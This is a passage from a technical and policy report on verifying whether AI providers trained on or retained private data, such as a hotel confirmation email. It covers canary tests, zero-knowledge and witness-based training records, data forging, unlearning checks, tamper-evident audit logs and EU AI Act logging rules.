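For each of two datasets, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models, 50 compliant and 50 violating. They set the threshold so that 10 per cent of the compliant models would exceed it. On RepliQA, a set of questions about documents, the test detected 67 per cent of the violating models, with an AUROC of 0.756. On QMSum, a set of meeting summaries, it detected 60 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.762.

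They also tried an ordinary text canary, a random string of ten tokens in the document, with 30 models of each kind. Its AUROC was 0.54, and it detected 10 per cent of the violating models at a 10 per cent false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. The behavioural version is therefore an advance, but it detected only 67 per cent of violations under laboratory conditions, and that estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 33 to 77 per cent.

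Some models trained on the data showed a clear signal and others showed none. Raising the allowed false positive rate from 1 to 10 per cent caught few more of them. If a training run didn't produce the behaviour being tested for, asking the model more questions probably won't help.

All these figures are for tests in which canaries made up 1 per cent of the training interactions. The signal was weaker at 0.5 per cent and almost vanished at 0.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues consider 1 per cent achievable because datasets for this kind of training can be small. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used about 31,000 interactions, so a tester would need about 310 canaries. At 0.1 per cent, the tester would have 31, which would be too few to detect.

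InstructGPT dates from 2022, though. The 310 canaries also have to be in the final training set. If a provider picks 31,000 interactions at random from a pool of ten million, a tester needs to have about 100,000 canaries in the pool for 310 to be selected. A regulator with a budget might be able to add that many, but the companion certainly couldn't.

The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. The two gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring, but models hundreds of times larger could behave differently. The larger models in Meng and colleagues' experiments learned marks more easily, but those experiments used ordinary fine-tuning.

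### What a result should do to a verifier's belief

A positive result from a test with a 10 per cent false positive rate does not mean that the provider is 90 per cent likely to be guilty. It depends on how likely a violation was beforehand. Let *v* be that prior probability, *t* the share of violations that the test catches, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

P(violation | positive) = *vt* / [*vt* + (1 − *v*)*f*]

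P(violation | negative) = *v*(1 − *t*) / [*v*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)].

With *t* = 0.67 and *f* = 0.10, the results are:

| Probability of violation before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 43% | 4% |
| 50% | 87% | 27% |

In the 10 per cent row, ten of every 100 providers break the promise. The test flags about seven of those ten, but also nine of the 90 honest ones, so most of the flagged providers are innocent. A positive result therefore justifies asking for records, but not a fine. A verifier who starts out thinking a provider is 50 per cent likely to be cheating, perhaps because a former employee has come forward, can be fairly confident of it after a positive result, but a negative result still leaves a probability of about one in four.

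If the true detection rate were 33 per cent, the bottom of the interval, a positive result would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to only 27 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to about 8 per cent.

Repeating the test on a later model can help. Two positive results would raise the estimated probability that the provider trained on the data from 10 per cent to about 83 per cent if the errors were independent, which requires separate training runs. But a tester who checks every new release and reports any single alarm will eventually accuse an honest provider. Over five releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

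### Using the test on a real provider

The 10 per cent false positive rate came from 50 compliant models that Chen and colleagues trained themselves. An outside verifier can't train 50 compliant copies of a commercial model, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to membership inference also applies here. The percentages in the table would hold only if the provider's models behaved like the small ones in the experiment.

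The tester might fix this by drawing the trigger and string at random and comparing them with unused ones. This would work for a business customer whose provider promises not to train on any part of the conversation, because an honest provider's model would not depend on which trigger and string were drawn. It would work less well for a promise that excludes only retrieved documents, because the tester's request names both the trigger and the string. An honest provider may train on that request, so its model could learn the pair without being trained on the document. Chen and colleagues did not try this version of the test.

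OpenAI's promise about connected Gmail accounts doesn't cover conversations that users submit as feedback, so a tester who clicks thumbs up may be giving the company permission to train on the fake email. A positive result would show that OpenAI had used the email, but not that it had broken its promise. Anthropic says it leaves raw connector content out of feedback records, so the same result would be stronger evidence of a broken promise in its case.

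Providers filter their data for quality before training, which could remove the canaries. Chen and colleagues argue that theirs should survive because they are human-like. That seems optimistic for strings like ZXYPRKLMQST, which produced the strongest signal in their experiments. Emoji worked less well, and repeated punctuation worked worst. A tester therefore has to choose between a canary that a filter is likely to remove and one that the model is unlikely to learn. A dishonest provider could also search for the trigger and delete every conversation that contains it.

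The score also requires the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues say OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces can supply some, but Huang and colleagues note that closed models such as Claude don't provide them. An interface that lists only the most likely next tokens won't help much, since a random string's tokens will rarely be among them. The tester could instead collect many answers and count how often the string appears. Suppose it appears in one answer in 1,000 without the trigger, and the trigger makes it 8 per cent more likely. Detecting that difference reliably would take about two million answers with the trigger and two million without.

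Some models never become available to outsiders. A provider might use the hotel email to train a research model, an internal coding assistant or a classifier that detects abuse. The reward model is also unavailable, even though it carries a much stronger signal of having been trained on the data than the model customers use. An auditor with access to it might get a clearer answer, if the provider handed over the right reward model.

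Even for a released model, a tester may wait a long time. An email that an agent reads in December might enter a training set in March and affect a model released in September, so a correct negative result in January would not rule out later training on the email. If the provider keeps the data for five years, the tester would have to check every new model released in that time. The signal may also fade within a training run. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted early in a training stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of that stage, although most of the remaining effect survived the later fine-tuning.

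The companion can't use any of these tests to find out whether a model trained on the real email, because it had no marker in it. A positive result would show that the provider probably uses documents like hers. A provider could also train on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from the emails. The rewriting could remove the booking number, the trigger and the secret word pairs but keep the detail that the traveller needs a refrigerator for insulin.

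## Proofs about what went into a training run

A provider knows which data it trained on, so it could give a verifier evidence about the training itself, and outsiders wouldn't have to infer it from the finished model. Canary tests need a marker planted in advance, but a complete and trustworthy record of a training run would let people look up any text they have a copy of, including the real hotel email.

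### Recording a training run

A language model trains in steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights so that the model would predict those examples better, and makes the change:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*θ*ₜ, *B*ₜ).

Here *θ*ₜ stands for the weights before step *t*, *B*ₜ for the batch, and *U* for the update rule. In practice, *U* also uses random seeds and running averages from earlier steps (the optimiser state).

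Before training, the provider commits to the data and the starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that the provider can't later match to different data, though the provider can reveal chosen parts of the data and show that they match the fingerprint. At every training step, the provider records fingerprints of the weights before the step (*θ*ₜ), the batch of data used (*B*ₜ) and the weights after the step (*θ*ₜ₊₁). The verifier checks that the record begins with the committed weights, that each step starts with the weights the previous step produced, and that the final fingerprint matches the released model.

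The verifier also has to check that each batch produced the recorded change. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes Proof-of-Learning, in which the provider saves copies of the model during training and the verifier reruns steps between them. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

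Proof-of-Learning is simple, but it reveals the weights and training data to the verifier. It also takes a lot of storage. Saving a two-billion-parameter model at each of 10,000 steps, at two bytes per weight, would take 40 terabytes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full statement a verifier would want: the released model came from public starting weights, by running a declared program on a dataset that matches a published commitment. The data can stay secret, but the training procedure can't, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), because the proof or the checking algorithm essentially contains it. Many companies treat their procedure as a trade secret.

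This statement doesn't mention the hotel email, so to show that the email is absent, the provider also has to prove that no item in the committed dataset matches it. Akgül and colleagues bind the data to a manifest of sources and licences, and enforce quotas on its use. A provider could set a quota of zero for connector emails, but the proof would cover only data labelled as connector email.

Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

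1. The provider adds up over *y* and sends the formula 5*x* + 3. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4, for which the formula gives 23. The provider sends *f*(4, *y*) = 8 + 7*y*, and the verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 5, for which the second formula gives 43, and checks that *f*(4, 5) is also 43.

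The verifier computed *f* at only one point. That saves little with four cases, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. A provider that lied about the total would have to send a wrong formula in some round, and a wrong formula matches the right one at very few of the huge number of values the verifier might pick. In a real proof, the commitment supplies the last value, and extra masking keeps the data hidden.

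### What the proofs cost

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its system, now called VeriLoRA, covers low-rank adaptation, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. For each training step, the system proves that the provider correctly ran the model on the data, computed the corrections and updated the added weights.

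These proofs are fairly quick to check but very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists VeriLoRA's proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, which normally takes 20 to 40 minutes, would therefore take two to four weeks to prove on one graphics processor. The proof has to account for every intermediate number. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so it can run on an 80-gigabyte processor only by handling one layer at a time.

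Akgül and colleagues report a much faster 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues note that Akgül's team doesn't give the model's size, so the figure is hard to interpret.

The newest figures, from October 2026, look better still. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. These figures are for a single 512-token text and are sums of separate measurements of the main operations. The times don't grow with the length of the training run.

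It doesn't grow because the system doesn't prove anything about the training run. The provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the provider proves that

*v* = *L*(*f*(*θ*, *S*)),

where *S* is the auditor's text, *f*(*θ*, *S*) is the model's output on it, *L* is a scoring rule such as the loss, and *v* is the claimed score. Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training because a low loss suggests that training achieved its goal. A provider could train on a million private emails and still produce a perfectly valid proof.

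The system could help with canary tests, though. Closed providers often withhold the probabilities those tests need, and this kind of proof would supply a trustworthy loss without revealing the weights. An auditor comparing a planted booking number with 999 unused ones would need 1,000 losses. If each loss needed a separate 131-second proof, the test would take about 36 hours of computing, which a regulator could reasonably ask for.

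### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, gave up proving every step in order to make a record that is cheap enough to keep during ordinary training. A recording program runs beside the training software and does the following at each step:

1. It fingerprints the weights, the optimiser state and the batch.
2. After the update, it fingerprints the new weights and optimiser state.
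3. It makes a random draw that the trainer can't predict, to decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests it replayed 1 per cent of steps.
4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The weights need a special fingerprint because the recorder has to process all of them at every step. The system multiplies each table of weights *θ* by a fixed random matrix *Q* that has fewer columns than *θ*, and hashes the result. If a trainer secretly changes the weights by *δ*, the fingerprint stays the same only if *δQ* = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to one row of weights can meet this condition only if it alters more entries than *Q* has columns. A secret change therefore either changes the fingerprint or alters many weights, which gives a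 replay more chances to find it.

The proven guarantee is still weak in the worst case. If a change escapes the fingerprint and leaves the optimiser state alone, a replay compares just one randomly chosen weight. If the trainer alters 1,000 of two billion weights in this way, the guaranteed chance of detection is 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million. The evidence for the weight fingerprint is therefore mostly experimental. When the researchers optimised a 100-million-parameter model to evade its fingerprint, the fingerprint still caught every altered model they report.

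For the data, the system uses an ordinary secure hash of each batch and a second hash that makes the text searchable. The second one covers every run of *L* consecutive tokens:

*H* = (*d*₁*a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *d*₂*a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *d*_L) mod *p*,

where *d*₁ to *d*_L are the tokens' numbers, *a* is a fixed base and *p* is a large prime. As a toy example, take *L* = 3, *a* = 10 and *p* = 97, and number the tokens "fridge", "for" and "insulin" as 4, 1 and 7. The hash is 417 mod 97, or 29. If the text has "medicine", numbered 8, in place of "insulin", the hash is 30.

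Someone with the hotel email can compute its hashes and search the record for them. A match indicates that the text was in a batch. If the record is valid and contains no match, the text was not in any declared batch. This check for absence is called an exclusion query. Unlike a search of the provider's disks, the linked record can give this assurance because it has an entry for every update from the starting weights to the released model.

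The same feature creates a small privacy problem, because anyone who can search the record and knows the hotel's template could check whether it contains likely names and conditions.

### How well the witnesses worked

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1 per cent of steps replayed, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or swapped in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training used at most 1.11 times as much memory and took at most 1.19 times as long, which is tolerable next to VeriLoRA's thousandfold slowdown. However, the largest test used two graphics processors, and commercial models are far bigger than those tested.

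Poisoning a model takes many more examples than one hotel email. If a trainer declared a harmless batch but trained on the email instead for a single step, the replay would miss the swap 99 times in 100. The system is much better at catching a company that trains on a whole category of private mail than one that trains on a single message.

The protection also depends on how much the verifier can see. Liu and Sharma claim protection against a trainer who falsely says it left out a text, but only for open training, where the verifier has both the model and the training data. For models with public weights, they claim a narrower protection against undeclared data, such as leaked test questions. They claim neither protection for a model that outsiders can reach only through an interface, which is how most people use ChatGPT or Claude.

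A verifier who can reach the model only through an interface can't compute the fingerprint of its weights, which stay on the provider's servers. The provider could therefore show a record with no violations for one model and use another to answer customers. A zero-knowledge proof attached to each answer could show that the recorded weights produced it, but Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes. An auditor with access to the servers could compare the weights directly, and could also act as the verifier in the open-training setting without the provider publishing anything.

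### What the recording program must be trusted for

The part of the recorder that produces the signatures runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls everything else there, including the training script, memory and storage. To protect the signing part, they ship it as an obfuscated virtual machine, a program scrambled so that whoever runs it shouldn't be able to work out or change how it operates. They make an "engineering assumption" that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record.

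Scrambling the software may not protect its signing keys from a large provider. A student competing on the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma have set up may not bother to break it, but a large provider has plenty of capable engineers. If one of them extracted the keys, the provider could sign a record of a training run that never happened. Attackers have extracted keys even from trusted execution environments, which keep them inside a chip.

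Some of the checking code also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe the barriers between the two as best-effort. Their stricter alternative replaces the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly. They introduced the scrambled version for speed, so its low overheads don't indicate the overhead of the stricter one.

Three other loopholes depend on procedure:

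- **Restarts.** A trainer could cheat, abandon any run in which a replay caught it, and try again. The verifier therefore has to register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure.
- **Data hidden in the code.** A trainer could build the emails into the update program, so that they never appear in a batch. The system measures the size of the compiled program to make this difficult.
- **Starting weights.** A trainer could train on the emails first and begin the recorded run from the resulting model. Liu and Sharma assume that an inspection of the starting weights would reveal large amounts of hidden data, but they don't prove it.

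The last one is a bigger worry for companies that build each model on the one before than for developers that imitate others' products, because a verifier would want a record for every earlier model in the chain.

### Different data, same weights

Thudi and colleagues identified a deeper problem with training records in 2021. A training step averages the changes computed from each example in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the hotel email would move it by 2 while the other example in the batch would move it by 4, for an average of 3. Two other examples that would move it by 1 and 5 also average 3, so the provider could log those instead, and a verifier who reran the step would get the same result.

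They call this forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two datasets as forgeable if a trainer can feasibly get the same model from either, up to a small error at each step. A provider accused of training on an email could therefore offer a log that reaches exactly the same weights without using the email. Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitutes exist for the standard training method under realistic assumptions, and found some for common models and datasets. They concluded that neither the final weights nor a log of intermediate ones can show that a text was absent from training, so a verifier has to audit the training process itself.

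Later work found forging harder than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors in forged logs with the ordinary differences between reruns. The errors were several orders of magnitude larger when the forger replaced a whole batch, so a verifier would notice them. Results varied when the forger replaced only one example in a large batch, and some errors were close to the differences between reruns. A provider that wanted to hide one hotel email would need to replace only one example.

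Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, worked out how rare suitable substitutes are. Let *ε* be the error that the verifier tolerates. Under some conditions on the model, the volume of possible data points that could replace a given one shrinks in proportion to

*ε*^((*d* − *r*)/2),

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the data and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter makes the set of substitutes ten billion times smaller. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which a verifier could spot with statistical tests on the logged batches.

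This argument is convincing for photographs or medical scans, where close copies are rare. It is less convincing for a hotel confirmation, because the chain sends nearly the same message to thousands of guests. Another guest's confirmation would probably move the weights in almost the same direction and would look entirely normal.

The better defence is to commit to the data before anyone has a reason to lie about it. Forging in the original sense happens after training, when a provider with a complete log edits it to remove an embarrassing example. A provider that published a commitment to each batch during training can't make that edit. The provider could still declare a false batch during training, but Training Witnesses replays a step on the same machine, so it can require the optimiser state to match exactly, which leaves much less room for a near copy.

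### Checking that a model has forgotten

People can ask a provider to erase their data. If the provider has already trained a model on it, erasure may require machine unlearning, which means removing the data's influence from the model. The provider can retrain without the data, which is expensive, or adjust the existing weights to approximate what retraining would produce.

Forging undermines both kinds of claim. If the provider could have reached its current weights without the email, then by some definitions it has already unlearned the email and needn't change anything. If it promises to retrain, it can submit a forged log of the old run. Questioning the model doesn't settle the matter either, because the provider controls the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) fooled such checks in about 97 per cent of trials with image classifiers,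 though checks on the models' internal activity did far better.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) combines unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs and includes defences against forging. Data contributors commit to their datasets beforehand. Someone who wants an item removed gives the trainer its position in the committed dataset, and the trainer proves that it removed the item. This could work well for a group of hospitals that knowingly train a model together. The companion in the hotel example never contributed a dataset, so she has no position to give. If the provider's records leave out her email, they will show nothing to remove.

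### Looking up the hotel email

Suppose a provider keeps a valid record of its training and lets an auditor search it. The user gives the auditor the hotel's confirmation email. Whether the search finds anything depends on what form the email was in when it entered the training data.

| What the provider trained on | Does a hash of the email match? |
|---|---|
| The email, word for word | Yes, if it is at least as long as the hash window |
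| The email with names and numbers masked | Only in long enough stretches between the masks |
| A paraphrase, or a synthetic email based on it | No, unless a long enough passage survives |
| The note "companion needs insulin storage" | No |
| A thumbs up for the agent's reply | No |
| A whole agent transcript that includes the email | Yes |

The last row is an advantage over tests on the finished model. A hash of the training input would depend on the email's words even if the model never learned to predict them, because the software reads the email during the step.

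The other rows are a serious gap for a promise that covers derived data. A feedback score, for example, is only a number, but it may reward the agent for a reply based on the email. Even small accidents can make the search fail, because an extra line break or a different way of splitting words into tokens changes every hash that includes it.

An auditor with access to the training data could do better by searching for "insulin" or reading samples. The auditor would then use the record to confirm that this was the data the provider used. But an auditor who found a sentence about a traveller who needs a refrigerator couldn't tell whether it came from this email, another guest's or a public travel forum unless the provider had recorded the source when it wrote the sentence.

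If an agent is trained with reinforcement learning, the record of its training might contain the reward model's scores but none of the emails. The auditor would also need training records for the reward model and any other model that wrote or graded training data.

Even flawless records cover only the models that the provider chose to record. If the provider trained an undisclosed model on the hotel email, every proof about the released agent would still be valid.

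## Logs as evidence of how data was used

A provider might use the hotel email for things other than training. A log of data use could cover those uses as well as training, by recording which programs opened the email, what they took from it, where they sent it and when they deleted it. Companies already keep logs to run their systems, so this would demand far less of them than a cryptographic proof. But the logs that engineers find useful are often poor evidence of the purpose for which data was used.

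### What the log has to contain

An ordinary server log might show that a mail tool answered a request at 14:02 in 0.3 seconds. That helps an engineer find a slow tool, but a verifier can't learn from it why the agent retrieved the mail. The AEPD says organisations should be able to trace data through its whole life, including where it came from, when a program extracted it, who transformed it, and the purpose and legal basis for using or moving it. An organisation that can't reconstruct this will find it hard to justify its compliance with purpose limitation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026).

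For the hotel task, the travel company's log might contain these entries, all filed under one task number:

| No. | Time | Event | Stated purpose | Source | Fields | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 Dec, 14:02 | Read | Change booking | Hotel email | Whole message | Model provider |
| 2 | 4 Dec, 14:02 | Save | Resume after a crash | Entry 1 | Whole message | Transcript database |
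| 3 | 4 Dec, 14:03 | Extract | Change booking | Entry 1 | Booking number, room type, refrigerator | Agent's memory |
| 4 | 4 Dec, 14:04 | Send | Change booking | Entry 3 | Booking number, new dates, refrigerator | Hotel |
| 5 | 9 Dec, 10:15 | Read | Repair a fault | Entry 2 | Whole message | Engineer 27 |
| 6 | 3 Jan, 02:00 | Delete | Retention limit | Entry 2 | Whole message | Transcript database |

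The source column links the note in the agent's memory to the email, and the company needs that link to erase both. The fields column shows that the agent read the whole message to get three details. Entry 5 lets a verifier ask specifically whether there was a fault on 9 December.

A verifier can also check deletion by looking for a later deletion entry for every copy in the log. Entry 6 records the deletion of the copy in entry 2. No entry records the deletion of the copy sent to the model provider in entry 1, so the verifier needs either the provider's own log or evidence that the provider keeps nothing. A deletion entry shows only that the database carried out a command, and a backup may still hold the email.

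The stated purpose is the least reliable column in the log, because the company's software can enter a false purpose there just as it can declare one to a database. Still, a false entry that records the time and the program's name is more useful to an investigator than a vague privacy policy.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A company could edit its log before showing it to anyone. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by combining each entry with the hash before it, as a server does when it measures its software:

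*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry. If the company changes the purpose in entry 5 to "Change booking", *h*₅ changes, and so does every later value. But the company could simply recompute those values, so the chain helps only if somebody outside the company already holds one of them. A company that wants people to believe its log should therefore hand over the latest value regularly, for instance to a regulator or a public website.

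Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. To connect entry 5 to the latest value in a log of a million entries, a verifier has to compute almost a million hashes and obtain all the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Guaranteeing the integrity of a register* (2015), a British government blog post, explains the idea with a public register of restaurant inspections. For a log with eight entries, it works like this:

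1. The company hashes each entry, which gives *a*₁ to *a*₈.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs, so *b*₁ = *H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂), and so on up to *b*₄.
3. It does the same again to get *c*₁ = *H*(*b*₁ ‖ *b*₂) and *c*₂ = *H*(*b*₃ ‖ *b*₄).
4. It hashes those two together to get the root, *r* = *H*(*c*₁ ‖ *c*₂), then signs and publishes it.

Suppose a verifier wants to check entry 5. The company supplies the entry and the hashes *a*₆, *b*₄ and *c*₁. The verifier hashes the entry to get *a*₅, combines it with *a*₆ to get *b*₃, combines that with *b*₄ to get *c*₂, and combines that with *c*₁. If the result equals the published root, entry 5 is in the log exactly as the company showed it.

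A log of eight entries requires three supplied hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries requires about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The verifier doesn't have to see anyone else's entries.

The company can also prove that it only added to the log. When the log had four entries, its root was *c*₁. The company supplies *c*₂, and the verifier combines it with the old root. If that gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs whose length isn't a power of two need a few more hashes. Verifiers have to compare roots with each other, because a dishonest company could keep two logs and show them to different people.

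This shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the company published the root. The software could have written false entries or failed to log some uses of the data. If a program copies the email into a training folder and logs nothing, every hash in the tree will still be correct.

### DeepMind's plan for hospital records

DeepMind, Google's AI company, tried to build a log without such omissions. It was processing patient records for British hospitals through Streams, an app that alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury. A deal with the Royal Free hospital in London covered 1.6 million records, and in July 2017 the ICO found that the project breached data protection law, according to a timeline by the campaign group medConfidential.

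*Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, March 2017) announced DeepMind's plan for a ledger that would gain an entry whenever any system interacted with patient data. Each entry would record how the data was used and why, such as to check a blood test against the health service's algorithm for detecting kidney injury. A Merkle tree would protect the entries. Hospitals would be able to search the ledger in real time and set alarms for unusual activity, and patients might eventually get access. DeepMind saw no need for a blockchain, in which many strangers have to agree on the record, because hospitals and national bodies could check the ledger.

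They said the hard part was ensuring "no blind spots", because the concept "falls apart" if software can use data without creating an entry. To rule that out, they expected to need mathematical proofs about the software, expert audits of the code and the data centre, and perhaps trustworthy hardware. The ledger would therefore not have been sufficient evidence on its own, because it would have depended on the same kind of assurance about running software that attestation is meant to provide.

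Later that year, DeepMind Health (2017) promised its independent reviewers some first steps, including a log of every access to stored patient data by people and machines. It also promised to start reducing the need for manual code audits, which suggests that people were still reading code to find unlogged accesses. In June 2018, King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company was "continuing to build" the system.

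Streams moved into Google that November. In August 2021 Google announced that it was closing its health division, and MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reported that Google was ending the app. Neither Google nor DeepMind appears to have announced that the audit system was finished or explained what happened to it.

In *DeepMind Health*, the design studio Projects by IF describes its prototypes for the project, including a log that patients could read, made with fictional data. People found a complete log overwhelming, so the studio showed them a little at first and more on request. The prototype that reached hospitals was a device for checking clinicians' identities, which is useful but doesn't show how a company uses data.

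A well-funded team with a strong reason to win back public trust apparently didn't produce a complete log in the time it had, even though it had only one fairly narrow app to cover. This doesn't show that a complete log is impossible, since the app was shut down. But a complete log would be much harder to build for a general-purpose agent with thousands of possible tools.

### Uses that don't reach the log

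Commercial products can also omit log entries by accident. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found such a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When Copilot summarised a file, the customer's audit log normally recorded which file it had read. If the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, that record could be missing. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential documents without leaving the usual trace. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but, according to Korman, decided not to notify customers. Their earlier logs may therefore contain gaps they don't know about, and a Merkle tree would not have revealed them because the missing entries were never recorded.

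A deployer can test for omissions by having the agent read a known number of files and counting the log entries. If the log misses 1 per cent of reads at random, 300 test reads have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one omission, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This calculation doesn't apply to the Copilot fault, which depended on how the user worded the request, so thousands of ordinary requests could have revealed no omissions. Comparing logs from different companies is a better check where possible. If the mail company's log records five opened messages and the travel company's log records one, the difference needs an explanation.

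A log can also record the wrong part of the system. Many companies check what their agent tells the user or sends outside, because a leak there does visible harm. AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, also monitored the messages between agents, their shared memory and the details they passed to tools. Chen and colleagues, summarizing that work, report that checking only the final output can miss substantial leaks inside the system. For example, the booking agent might tell a restaurant-finding agent that the user's partner takes insulin. The user sees a list of restaurants, which doesn't reveal that the detail went to another agent.

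Logging those internal messages would expose the leak. It would also put the insulin in the log.

### The log as another copy

A log can prove that the agent sent the hotel a request for a refrigerator and nothing about insulin only if it contains what the agent sent. It may also have to contain the email the agent opened, to prove that the agent needed to open it. Adding this content makes the log more convincing but also brings it closer to being the retained copy that the provider promised not to keep.

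The AEPD calls activity logs a "shadow memory". It accepts that they can protect people by making actions traceable and discouraging abuse. But it warns that logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance" that goes beyond what privacy and security require, and that a company may reuse the personal data in them for other purposes. It gives adjusting language models as an example, so a log kept to show that nobody trained on the email could itself be used for training.

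The risk is greatest where several activities share one component. If a company uses the same language model for travel, recruitment and customer complaints, the model's log contains prompts from all three, including details about people who have no connection to the company. When an outside provider runs the model, these prompts accumulate on the provider's machines.

Yet the same guidance recommends logging the information that agents process, the sources they consult and the services they call, both input and output. The AEPD partly reconciles the two by separating the logs. It advises a "no log" or zero-retention policy for the shared model, which would record only the origin and type of each request. Each activity would keep its own log of the content, under the rules of the organisation responsible for that activity.

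This is sensible for the deployer, and it reduces the number of companies that hold the insulin detail. But it leaves an outside verifier with less evidence about the model provider, because the provider has no content log to show. Its customers then have to rely on something like attestation to confirm that it didn't copy the email. The companion's detail also remains in the travel company's log. If she makes an access request, the company has to search that log too. Osborne Clarke notes that such requests can cover prompts and other intermediate material.

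### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make logs compulsory for high-risk systems, although it wasn't written to enforce purpose limitation. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use, the database searched and the input that led to a match. It doesn't require any system to record why it read a particular piece of data.

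Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*), and deployers have the same duty (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both rules apply unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The storage limitation rule could therefore justify deleting a log sooner, but a company would need a good argument.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new starting dates:

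- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent that moves hotel bookings would not normally count as high-risk, so even after 2028 the Act probably won't require a log of what it did with the companion's medical need.

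*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the required logs should cover more than inputs, outputs and tool calls when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone was really supervising. That may be right, but such logs would contain much more information about the people involved.

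### Logging less

A company could log a hash of the email instead of its text. A user who still has the email can hash it and confirm that the entry refers to it. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover the words, but they can guess them. If the log contains the hash of a "special request" field, a curious employee can hash "insulin", "dialysis" and a few thousand other medical terms and check for a match in a fraction of a second. A nine-digit booking number has a billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can try them all in seconds.

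Hashing the whole message makes guessing harder, but most of the wording comes from the hotel's template. With 1,000 possible guests, 365 arrival dates and 200 special requests, there are 73 million versions, and trying them all is still easy.

The usual remedy is to hash the text together with a long random number *s*:

*H*(*s* ‖ *x*).

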